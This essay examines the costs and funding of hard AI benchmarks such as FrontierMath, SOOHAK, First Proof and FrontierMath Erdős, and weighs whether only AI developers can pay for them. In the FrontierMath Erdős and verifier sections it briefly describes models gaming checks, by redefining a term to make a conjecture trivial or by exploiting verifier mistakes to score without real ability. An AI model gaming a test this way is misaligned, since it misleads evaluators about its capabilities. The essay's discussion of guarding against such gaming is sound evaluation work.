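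Coefficient Giving gave Epoch a $70,000 grant to improve FrontierMath. Part of the grant was meant for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt a subset of the problems, according to the funder's description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. The rest was for testing whether the benchmark fully captured what models could do.

### Running the models

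Running each new model on a finished benchmark also costs money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for what Epoch lists as a "compute budget". That is more than the Korean ministry spent on all of SOOHAK, though Epoch does not say how much is for benchmarks rather than other research.

The bill depends on how often and how long the models run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to get a reliable average. Programming tasks can take far longer than exam questions. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One attempt at the hardest tasks can use hundreds of millions of tokens or even a billion, as Epoch AI explained in a 2026 episode of its podcast. (Tokens are the fragments of text for which developers usually charge.)

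A benchmark builder with little money for evaluation may underestimate what models can do. With standard settings, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% of SOOHAK's Challenge problems in at least one of three attempts. With more reasoning effort and a token limit five times as high, it solved 29.7%. Son and colleagues left out larger systems such as GPT-5 Pro because of their budget.

Stewart reports an estimate by two of Epoch's researchers that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold per year. This doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators mostly want to test the newest models soon after release, when the best performance is still expensive. Cottier makes this point in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* and guesses that thorough, timely evaluation will take "millions of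 dollars per year". He gives no breakdown, and seems to mean evaluation of frontier models in general rather than of one benchmark.

A developer's free usage can cover these runs, but the builder then relies on the goodwill of a company it is testing.

### The price of a month's use

Reading (c) depends on the cost of replacing a benchmark, so the table divides several construction costs by a possible useful life. The last row uses $2 million for "millions of dollars", a phrase from the same podcast.

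| | Total | Per month if it lasts 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, middle estimate | $403,000 | $67,000 | $34,000 | $17,000 |
| SOOHAK, whole grant | $550,000 | $92,000 | $46,000 | $23,000 |
| GDPval, review only | $566,000 | $94,000 | $47,000 | $24,000 |
| FrontierMath, high estimate | $1,140,000 | $190,000 | $95,000 | $48,000 |
| "Millions" | $2,000,000 | $333,000 | $167,000 | $83,000 |

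Running and maintaining the benchmark adds further costs every month it is in use. If Epoch's $600,000 for computing had to last a year, it would come to $50,000 a month across all its projects, about the same monthly cost as building SOOHAK and using it for a year.

The podcast's host, putting the pessimistic case to two Epoch staff members, said that benchmarks like FrontierMath approach saturation within one or two years and that "we're having to spend millions of dollars to build these benchmarks". Neither guest disputed the figure, but it deserves less weight than SOOHAK's stated budget because he was asking a question rather than reporting accounts, and it isn't clear whether he meant each benchmark or several together.

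Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, agreed that costs are rising. He suspected that the benefits would rise as fast, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, he argued, the only team with an unsaturated one would have something very valuable. This is a good argument that somebody should pay for hard benchmarks, but the people who benefit from a public score don't automatically fund its builder.

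Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, cited GPQA as a benchmark that was worth the expense. Experts wrote and reviewed its science questions and tried questions from outside their own fields, so the builders could confirm, for instance, that a physicist found the chemistry questions hard. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023, and Burnham thinks it took about two years to saturate, whereas some supposedly hard mathematics tests saturated as soon as OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. He didn't say how much GPQA cost, so we can't calculate its cost per month of use.

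Funders can pay for a benchmark that is meant to last, but nobody knows beforehand how long models will take to saturate it. Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard, yet models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Burnham recommended releasing a small trial first and abandoning the project if models do well. He also thought that a benchmark can be informative even if it is saturated on release, since it shows what models have learned to do. That is true, but a funder who wanted to track progress for two years would still need to pay for another benchmark.

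Esposito and Zhang expect the price of a replacement to rise steeply, but how fast it will rise is uncertain. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which sells the kind of expert work that their pay records cover and benefits if customers believe that expert judgement is scarce and worth a premium. This doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who were buying questions.

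Hard questions probably get more expensive to write as models improve. One SOOHAK contributor recalled that, in a project earlier in 2025, a single specialised paper could sometimes supply a hard problem. As models became better at searching the literature, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers. A Challenge problem often took a day or more to write. Adamczewski, by contrast, guessed that AI tools doubled his speed in building benchmarks, although he stressed how bad people are at judging this. Burnham thought AI was much less useful for coming up with suitable unsolved problems. None of these accounts measures how steeply the cost rises.

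### Which readings the costs support

The cost figures don't support reading (a), that no hard benchmark can exist without developer money. About half a million dollars of public money paid for SOOHAK, which the strongest models tested mostly failed. Even if SOOHAK is easier than FrontierMath, the cost estimates for FrontierMath are at most $1.14 million, which a government or a large foundation could also afford.

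The lower estimates make it less convincing that FrontierMath in particular needed OpenAI (reading (b)) because money was short. They don't rule this out, because we don't know what other funders offered. Costs have even less to do with reading (d), that the money must come with ownership or exclusive access. A public sponsor can impose restrictive terms too. SOOHAK's contract, for example, required strict confidentiality, and its writers had to transfer their rights.

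Reading (c), that nobody else can keep paying as costs rise, is the only one the figures could support. If a benchmark costs $1.14 million and lasts a year, and each new generation costs twice as much and lasts half as long, the yearly bill rises to $4.6 million and then to $18 million. Coefficient Giving's latest general grant to Epoch, in October 2026, was $22.7 million, and it has to pay for much else. Philanthropy could easily afford the first bill and probably the second, but the third would take most of the largest grant that Epoch lists.

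Burnham suggested measuring benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Stewart reports estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year at their current rate, so even $18 million would be less than 0.02% of their revenue. If the cost of benchmarks grows with the industry and philanthropic budgets do not, developers may eventually be the only ones who can pay. This assumes that costs keep doubling as benchmark lives shrink, and that builders find no cheaper way to make a test hard.

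## Hard benchmarks that need less money

The figures above assume that a builder pays experts to invent each question along with its answer. Builders have found at least four ways to avoid this expense. They can use results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, use problems that nobody has solved, generate questions from recent theorems with software, or ask a model to rebuild an existing computer program. All four make questions cheaper to write, but someone still has to pay for grading, computing or both.

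### Unpublished results from working mathematicians

Mathematicians often prove small results on the way to larger ones and don't publish them for months. In February 2026, eleven researchers released ten questions based on such results. They had already solved each question with a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and revealed the answers about a week later, on 13 February.

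The project received no funding, apart from a planning meeting hosted by the Simons Institute, a research centre in Berkeley. None of its authors worked for an AI company while contributing. The project could manage without a budget because universities and research funders had already paid for the research behind the problems. One second-round problem came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, far more than Epoch's $7,500 fee for a Tier 4 problem would have covered.

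The supply is small, though. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few such questions a year, and each can be used only once because the organisers publish it. With ten questions, the standard error for a model that can solve half of them is about 16 percentage points. The questions also weren't completely secret. Abouzaid and colleagues tried them on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand, and by their reading of the terms of service, Google kept such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

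Nobody formally graded the first round, and its authors did not consider it a benchmark. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much the AI had done without human help. The organisers therefore set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and ran the next tests themselves.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported the results in June in *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (software that calls a model many times and checks its work) built by university teams. Running the systems on the ten problems cost between $117 for ChatGPT and $4,799 for the most expensive harness. Thirty specialists then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them, and two or three read each solution.

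Those specialists received "modest research funding". If each had worked two eight-hour days at $75 an hour, roughly the rate for participants in SOOHAK's human baseline, grading would have cost about $36,000, or $920 per solution. That is cheap compared with writing a benchmark from scratch, but the organisers have to pay for grading again with every new system.

To help meet such costs, First Proof asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems it was considering for the test, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. Both also donated to the third round, which included their systems. First Proof (2026) lists the other supporters of that round as DARPA (the US defence research agency), Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and two philanthropic funds.

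| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof allowed | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems the organisers tested | no formal test | 4 | 5 |
| Expert graders | none | 30 | 30 |
| Best system's correct answers | not graded | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Developers that donated | none | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |

So developers became sponsors of First Proof once it needed graders, but they didn't get what OpenAI got from Epoch. First Proof publishes the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs after each round, which leaves nothing for a donor to own or keep from its competitors. It tests only publicly available models, and Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal ones. This is evidence against reading (d), that the money must come with ownership or exclusive access.

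A milder worry is that First Proof solicits money from companies it may soon grade. Blind refereeing protects the scores from bias, but not the choice of which systems to test or how the organisers describe the results. First Proof's announcements name the donors without giving amounts, so it is hard to judge whether the foundations and DARPA alone could have paid for everything.

The later rounds may also have been too easy to count as frontier-difficulty. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system in June got "six or seven" problems basically right. First Proof's later comparison implies that it got seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got five. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36, and a harness built mainly on Astra solved nine. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, although the permitted proofs were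 longer than before.

The October scores also depend on how often a system guessed, because First Proof had introduced negative marks for wrong answers. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank and solved three of the others, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

Longer problems might be harder, but they would take longer to referee. If First Proof's problems are to stay hard as models improve, the project may save less on experts than its first round suggested.

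### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems are free to use and have no known answers that could leak, but solutions are hard to grade because nobody has one to compare them with. Epoch uses its verifiers to grade solutions in FrontierMath: Open Problems. For a newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, it uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that lets a computer check every step.

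The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of these problems, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. He picked those he considered most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents the selected problems as 68 conjectures written in Lean. A library maintained by Google DeepMind already contained 50 of the statements. The builders used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

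A model has 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access but can use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without extra assumptions. Otherwise, a model could cheat, for example by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. The benchmark is therefore very hard, and its builders did not have to commission any questions.

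But the low scores also make the test less useful for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, so the test can't currently distinguish them. The Lean requirement may partly explain the low scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version others later wrote was 1.2 million lines. A model might find a correct argument and still use up its $300 before translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

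The choice of problems is also narrow. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom, so one new idea could conceivably solve several at once. Solutions will spread online and into training data, although Epoch can drop solved problems when it compares later models.

Most of the expense is now in running models rather than writing problems. One model's run cost roughly $20,000. At $300 per attempt, testing six models on a problem costs up to $1,800, which is more than South Korea's entire grant for SOOHAK divided by the number of Challenge problems (about $1,600 each). Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets, outside the official benchmark. Astra then solved three more problems, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000.

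It is unclear who paid this bill. Epoch AI names no funder in the announcement, and its list of donors and clients has no entry for the benchmark. Coefficient Giving gave $600,000 for computing in July 2026, less than two months before the release, and that would have been enough to cover the bill. OpenAI must have helped at least in kind, since Epoch tested a pre-release version of Astra, but Epoch does not say whether it paid for the usage. There is no sign that a developer's cash funded FrontierMath Erdős, though Google DeepMind's library and OpenAI's early access made the work easier.

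FrontierMath Erdős is a good example for reading (c), which concerns a continuing supply of hard tests. When models improve, a builder can select from hundreds of remaining problems without paying more for each. But as Bloom points out, the problems in the catalogue differ greatly in difficulty and importance, and he has already taken his favourites. Another set, OEIS Open, has 492 conjectures that software translated into Lean from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the mathematical significance of these conjectures as uncertain.

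### Questions generated from new theorems

A third approach is to have AI write the questions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, start from about 400 recent mathematics papers and look for theorems that tell you how to calculate something. Their system then works as follows:

1. One AI agent sorts the papers by subject.
2. A second turns a theorem into a question template, in which some of the numbers can vary. It produces two or three templates per paper.
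3. A third writes a Python program that picks suitable numbers and calculates the answer.
4. A fourth runs the program and rejects questions that fail its checks.

For example, one template comes from a theorem about graphs built from groups. Setting its variable n to 181 gives a question whose answer is 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, a number with 384 digits. The system produced 891 templates. Ma and colleagues then tried the questions on five leading models and removed any that all five solved.

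The builders call the method low-cost and contrast it with expert-written tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Specialists still had to check a random sample of 100 questions. They solved each one from scratch and agreed with the generated answer on 98. The builders can also refresh the test, perhaps monthly, as new papers appear. LemmaBench and arXivMath, two benchmarks described in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), also take their problems from recent papers.

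EternalMath's questions seem somewhat easier than the best expert-written ones. GPT-5.2 scored 49.4% on them, and most other models scored below 40%. Ma and colleagues measure difficulty as one minus the models' average score, which gives 0.67 for EternalMath and 0.76 for the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

About half of the questions form a "Hard" tier on which no model scored above 7.7%. This figure is partly circular because a question counted as hard if at most one of the five screening models had solved it, and those same models were then scored on the tier. The tier's apparent similarity in difficulty to FrontierMath at its launch is therefore partly due to how the questions were selected.

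Wrong answers could also be concentrated in the Hard tier. Two errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. If all the faulty questions were in the Hard tier, up to one in seven of its questions could be faulty. Ma and colleagues found that giving models the exact theorem and definitions from the source paper hardly improved their scores. They attribute this to weak reasoning, which may well be right, but faulty questions would have the same effect. A separate audit of the Hard tier would help to settle which explanation is right.

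The method can't produce questions that ask for a proof, which excludes much of mathematics. EternalMath is also not independent of developers, since six of its seven authors work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that trains its own models. None of those models were tested, and the builders say they have made the data and programs public. A university could presumably run the same method without Tencent.

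### Rebuilding existing programs

MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch and METR, uses software that people have already written. A model has to rebuild a program without its source code, using its documentation and observing how it behaves. The original program provides the correct outputs, so a grader can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

The builder can make the test harder by choosing a larger program instead of hiring someone to invent a more difficult question. This is useful because models had mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release. But the builder still needs engineers to choose suitable programs, test enough of their behaviour and stop the model from copying the original. If the source code is public, a model may also remember parts of it from training. A larger program mainly tests whether a model can keep working accurately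 for a long time, which is an important difficulty in programming but not the only one.

Longer tasks also cost more to run. Abouzaid and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's list price of $2 per million input tokens in their accounts. At that price, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost about $2,000. Discounts for text the model has already processed could reduce this considerably, while text the model writes costs six times as much as input.

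METR helped build MirrorCode and probably paid for part of the work. Epoch AI lists METR as a client in 2025 for "Building a software engineering benchmark". The entry doesn't mention MirrorCode or a sum, but the description and date fit. METR refuses money from AI companies, so if it did pay, one nonprofit commissioned a demanding benchmark from another without a developer's money. METR does accept free model usage from developers, which would still be valuable for tests this long.

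### Subjects that still need paid experts

These designs work best where correct answers are easy to recognise. That is true of much of programming and of the parts of mathematics that people can state in Lean or reduce to a calculation. It is only partly true of theoretical physics. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, none with a reference solution. Evaluators judged that GPT-6 Astra solved 14% of them and that every other system solved less than 8%. Grading the 574 submissions took 2,296 reviews, and the grades are still reviewers' opinions rather than machine-checked proofs.

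In laboratory science, checking a new idea may require an experiment, but First Proof's approach could still work for some questions because laboratories also have unpublished results. A builder could ask models to predict an experiment's outcome and compare the predictions with what the scientists found. This would cost little beyond collecting the results, but it would not measure whether a model can design a good experiment or notice that one has gone wrong.

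Hard benchmarks are more difficult to build cheaply in medicine and law. Hospitals and courts have many old cases with known outcomes, but a patient can recover after poor treatment and a lawyer can lose with a good argument. Grading the quality of advice therefore requires doctors or lawyers to decide what a good answer contains, and probably several of them, because they will sometimes disagree. For GDPval, review alone cost an estimated $429 per task. The claim that builders must pay for each hard question is thus much more plausible for medicine and law than for mathematics, where the dispute about developer money began.

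## Who else pays for hard benchmarks

Even when a builder has to pay experts, the cost argument still depends on its third premise, that only developers will pay enough. Foundations, governments, pooled funds and companies that sell training data have all funded benchmarks. But they have their own interests, and several of the largest donors have owned part of a developer.

### Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch

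Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations, and nearly all of that from one foundation. Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, if one adds up the grants that Epoch AI lists. The other donors with a stated sum gave about $2.2 million altogether, or roughly 4% of the total. (Epoch leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no figure for Schmidt Sciences.)

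Here are the four largest general support grants, next to the two estimates of what FrontierMath's first 300 problems cost:

| Date given by Epoch | Grant | Multiple of middle estimate ($403,000) | Multiple of high estimate ($1.14 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | 17 | 6 |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | 10 | 4 |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | 21 | 7 |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | 56 | 20 |

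These multiples overstate how easily Epoch could have afforded FrontierMath, because it had other work to pay for and the grant had to cover more than one year. The $4.1 million was for two years, according to *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. That is about $2.1 million a year, of which FrontierMath would have used a fifth under the middle estimate and more than half under the high one.

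In 2023, when Epoch had 13 staff, it hoped to raise about $3.4 million to cover October 2024 to September 2025. Another $403,000 would have added 12% to that budget, which a growing organisation could perhaps have found. Another $1.14 million would have added a third, probably forcing Epoch to raise new money or cancel other work. So the size of the grant doesn't show that Epoch had money to spare.

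Epoch and Good Ventures also disagree about the date of the $4.1 million grant. Epoch puts it in April 2024, before it hired Glazer to work on FrontierMath, but Good Ventures puts it in February 2025, three months after Epoch announced the benchmark. If Good Ventures is right, this grant is not evidence of what Epoch could afford in 2024, and the relevant grant is the $6.9 million from April 2023.

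Epoch's date fits the other records better​.

Epoch AI raised "over ten million dollars" in 2025, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). The other donations Epoch dates to that year total just under $10 million. Another $4.1 million would have brought the total to about $14 million, which would be an odd amount to describe as "over ten million".

Besides OpenAI, Anthropic also paid Epoch for benchmark work in 2024. Epoch lists the project as a "small pilot for new benchmark" and doesn't give its subject or price. Google DeepMind and xAI later became clients for model evaluations. So a benchmark builder funded mainly by grants, as Epoch is, can still have several developers as customers.

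### The call for agent benchmarks

In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited applications for grants to build benchmarks for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It wanted to know how close agents were to doing "consequential real-world tasks", and it offered to cover the costs of computing and model usage as well as development. It accepted applications from universities, nonprofits and individuals, and was also willing to fund projects inside companies.

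Five of the resulting grants came to about $4.9 million:

| Recipient | What the benchmark was to test | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research | $1,700,000 |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 |
| Princeton University | Software engineering | $1,045,620 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Web-based work of engineers, managers and accountants | $547,452 |
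| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 |

Even the smallest of these, which Open Philanthropy spread over two years, was larger than the middle estimate for FrontierMath, and the largest was well above the high estimate.

At least one grant led to a hard test. Open Philanthropy's Carnegie Mellon grant funded a project led by Graham Neubig, a computer scientist whose group released TheAgentCompany in December 2024. The benchmark simulates a small software firm and gives agents 175 office tasks. The best agent at the time finished only about a quarter of them, though FrontierMath was much harder at launch.

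In the two months before Epoch hired Glazer, its largest donor awarded $2.75 million for two other benchmarks. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* dates the first grant to July 2024, and its *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* dates the second to August. This timing is relevant to reading (b), that FrontierMath in particular needed developer money.

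Open Philanthropy might still not have funded FrontierMath. Its call was for tests of agents doing practical work, and a set of mathematics problems with short answers would have been a poor fit. Epoch has not said whether it applied, or whether Open Philanthropy was among the funders it approached. If Open Philanthropy did turn FrontierMath down, the subject is at least as plausible a reason as the price.

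Such grants bring their own conflicts of interest. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, also develops AI agents, and critics complained that the foundation was paying people who advance the technology it worries about. A researcher may also design a test around the strengths of their own agent, which could skew the scores. Other groups can check for this if the tasks are public, but public tasks can end up in training data.

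### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch has built one hard mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money and started another with a grant from a foundation, Schmidt Sciences. The grant, made in December 2025, was for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. The amount is not public, but Epoch's threshold for listing donations implies it was at least $70,000. The pilot came out early in 2026 with 14 problems, and by 31 July Epoch had expanded the set to 50.

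Working mathematicians propose problems from their own research, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) checks that the problems are interesting enough. For the pilot, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though Epoch AI reports that contributors thought these might be no better than noise. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but they showed little promise on the open problems and sometimes gave up.

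#### How a verifier works

A verifier relies on some mathematical objects being much easier to check than to find. One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can check a proposed table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes very little time. But there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill in the table, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

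Other problems require a general method. The model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows an answer and a brute-force search would take far too long. If the algorithm succeeds, it very probably works in general, but the test doesn't prove that it does.

The need for a verifier limits what Epoch AI can ask. Most of the problems require a concrete object or an algorithm, which excludes a great deal of important mathematics. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch thinks at least 10% of the problems, and perhaps as many as 40%, are impossible to solve in the required form. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

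Open Problems doesn't fully replace FrontierMath either. Epoch retires each problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the answer, and it doesn't give models a percentage score. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but ranking two models requires a different test.

#### What OpenAI buys

Epoch AI has promised to sell access to the verifiers to everyone on equal terms, but OpenAI is still the only buyer. Whenever a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Epoch says it uses the proceeds to expand the benchmark and that the main cost is paying mathematicians.

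Access to a verifier is much less valuable than access to FrontierMath's solutions. OpenAI can make thousands of attempts and use the verifier to pick out any that succeed, while a company without access has to email its solutions to Epoch or write its own verifier. A verifier for the Hadamard matrix problem is simple to write. Anthropic hadn't bought access, but in August 2026 one of its researchers reported a solution to that problem, crediting three people and Claude. Verifiers that rely on specialised mathematical software would be harder to reproduce.

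OpenAI could also use a verifier in training by rewarding a model each time the verifier accepts its answer. Training this way with FrontierMath's solutions could produce a high score without much mathematical ability. But a model that satisfies the verifier for an unsolved problem has usually found something new, unless it exploited a mistake in the verifier. That possibility is one reason for mathematicians to confirm each solution before Epoch counts it.

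Developers do not control Open Problems, but whether it is financially independent of them is less clear. OpenAI had bought access by the time the full set launched in July 2026, and Epoch has not published how much OpenAI paid. A foundation paid to start the benchmark, but OpenAI's money may have covered most of the 36 additional problems.

Having only one customer also gives Epoch some reason to choose problems that OpenAI would like to solve. The editorial board makes this less worrying, since OpenAI has no say over which problems the three mathematicians find interesting. A second buyer would help more. So would publishing the price, because equal terms do little for a university mathematics department if only a large company can afford them.

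### Donors with stakes in developers

Foundations don't train models, but several of Epoch's donors have invested in companies that do. Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving's main donor), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, is a former chief executive of Google and made most of his fortune from its shares.

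*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which is to reinvest the returns. This reduces their personal interest in Anthropic's success, but their philanthropic funds may still grow with the company's value. They also donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017.

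There are personal ties too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) notes. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

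For a donor's shares to distort a benchmark, the donor would have to influence the builder, and the builder would have to change the questions or the published scores. Both steps are possible, especially when one foundation supplies about 96% of the itemised donations. But the results so far don't look like favouritism towards Anthropic. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is only one case, and a computer checked the proofs, which left little room for bias in the grading.

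A donor is more likely to influence which benchmarks exist. A foundation worried about dangerous AI will tend to fund tests of dangerous abilities, and a builder hoping for its next grant will tend to propose them. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged part of this problem. Transformer quotes it as saying that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other funders to correct its blind spots.

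New donors may not bring much variety, because many of them will come from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer put at about $37.8 billion in total at the company's February 2026 valuation. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Some nonprofits would have to turn down such gifts, as METR does.

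Foundation money also rises and falls with the AI industry. Tallinn, who has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, says that the amount he gives depends on his net worth, and that he can't easily sell his shares in start-ups. This is less of a problem for benchmarks if share prices fall because models have stopped improving, since existing tests will last longer and builders will need fewer replacements. Benchmarks would suffer if share prices fell while models kept improving, for instance because competition had wiped out the developers' profits.

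### Governments

South Korea's science ministry paid for SOOHAK, the clearest case of a government funding a hard expert-written benchmark. DARPA has also supported First Proof, but alongside developers. European governments have mostly bought advice from Epoch. Epoch's client list shows technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026 and consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, but no test set for either.

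The UK department also runs the AI Security Institute, which writes its own tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. It gives away Inspect, the software it runs them on, but keeps many of the tests private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses some private benchmarks that it built with universities and other agencies.

Secrecy makes sense for these tests because a detailed exam on attacking computer networks could help an attacker. But outsiders can't check the questions for errors or run the tests on models the government hasn't chosen. A private government test may be very useful to ministers and still not replace a benchmark like FrontierMath, whose builder regularly publishes scores for competing models.

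Governments can have a stake in the results too. A government that has invested in a local developer might prefer a test on which that developer does well. Company sponsors raise a similar worry, but a government can usually disclose the contract and has less reason to demand the answers.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He argued that philanthropy should build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the same people. Berger has an obvious interest in arguing for philanthropy, but SOOHAK fits his point reasonably well, since the ministry supplied the money and the people who did the work were mostly outside researchers.

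### Data vendors

Data vendors already employ the experts that a benchmark builder needs, and a difficult test is good advertising for the vendors. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered a $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The pool averages $200 per question over the final 2,500 questions, less than SOOHAK's average of about $280. At least 1,950 questions won no prize money, so co-authorship of the paper must have mattered to many of their writers.

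The leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in January 2025, so it was a frontier-difficulty benchmark. No developer had commissioned it, and most of the questions are public, so no developer has exclusive access to those.

But Google was Scale AI's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025, Reuters reported that June. The same month, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and Google was reportedly preparing to take its business elsewhere. Meta's purchase came after the exam's release, so it can't have affected the original questions, but a developer now owns almost half of one of the organisations behind a test that its competitors take.

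Mercor, another company that supplies experts to developers, released the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best of the eight agents in the first comparison completed 24% of them on the first attempt. Mercor published the tasks and the grading criteria.

A vendor has little reason to favour one customer's model, since that would annoy the others, but it does have a reason to make every model look bad in the subjects for which it sells training data. If a bank's assistant fails three-quarters of Mercor's tasks, its developer may buy more examples written by bankers. The vendor also profits if developers buy data that resembles the test. Mercor published its tasks, which at least lets outsiders judge whether they are fair.

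Vendors are a weak counterexample to the claim that developers have to pay. They show that a builder doesn't need a commission, but the money probably comes from developers in the end. A hard test built by a vendor with mostly non-AI customers would be better evidence, since that vendor's budget wouldn't depend on developers.

### Pooled funds

If several competitors pay into one fund, none of them can easily claim a test as its own. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt. If four companies split the cost of FrontierMath equally, each would pay $285,000 even on the high estimate.

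Pooling separates the companies from the test they pay for only if someone else chooses the projects and the companies all get the same access or none. They would still have some common interests. For example, all four might prefer a test that avoids a weakness their models share, and none would gain from a test on which an outside competitor does best.

The AI Safety Fund has mostly funded research into safety and dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show whether pooled money can produce another FrontierMath. First Proof's third round, funded by a mix of developers, foundations and DARPA, is a closer comparison, but that money paid for graders, not problems. A pool for a new expert-written benchmark would have to raise more, and each developer would be tempted to let its competitors pay.

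### How far other payers could replace developers

Reading (a), that no hard benchmark can exist without developer money, is false on any ordinary definition of that term. SOOHAK, the pilot of Open Problems and probably TheAgentCompany count against it.

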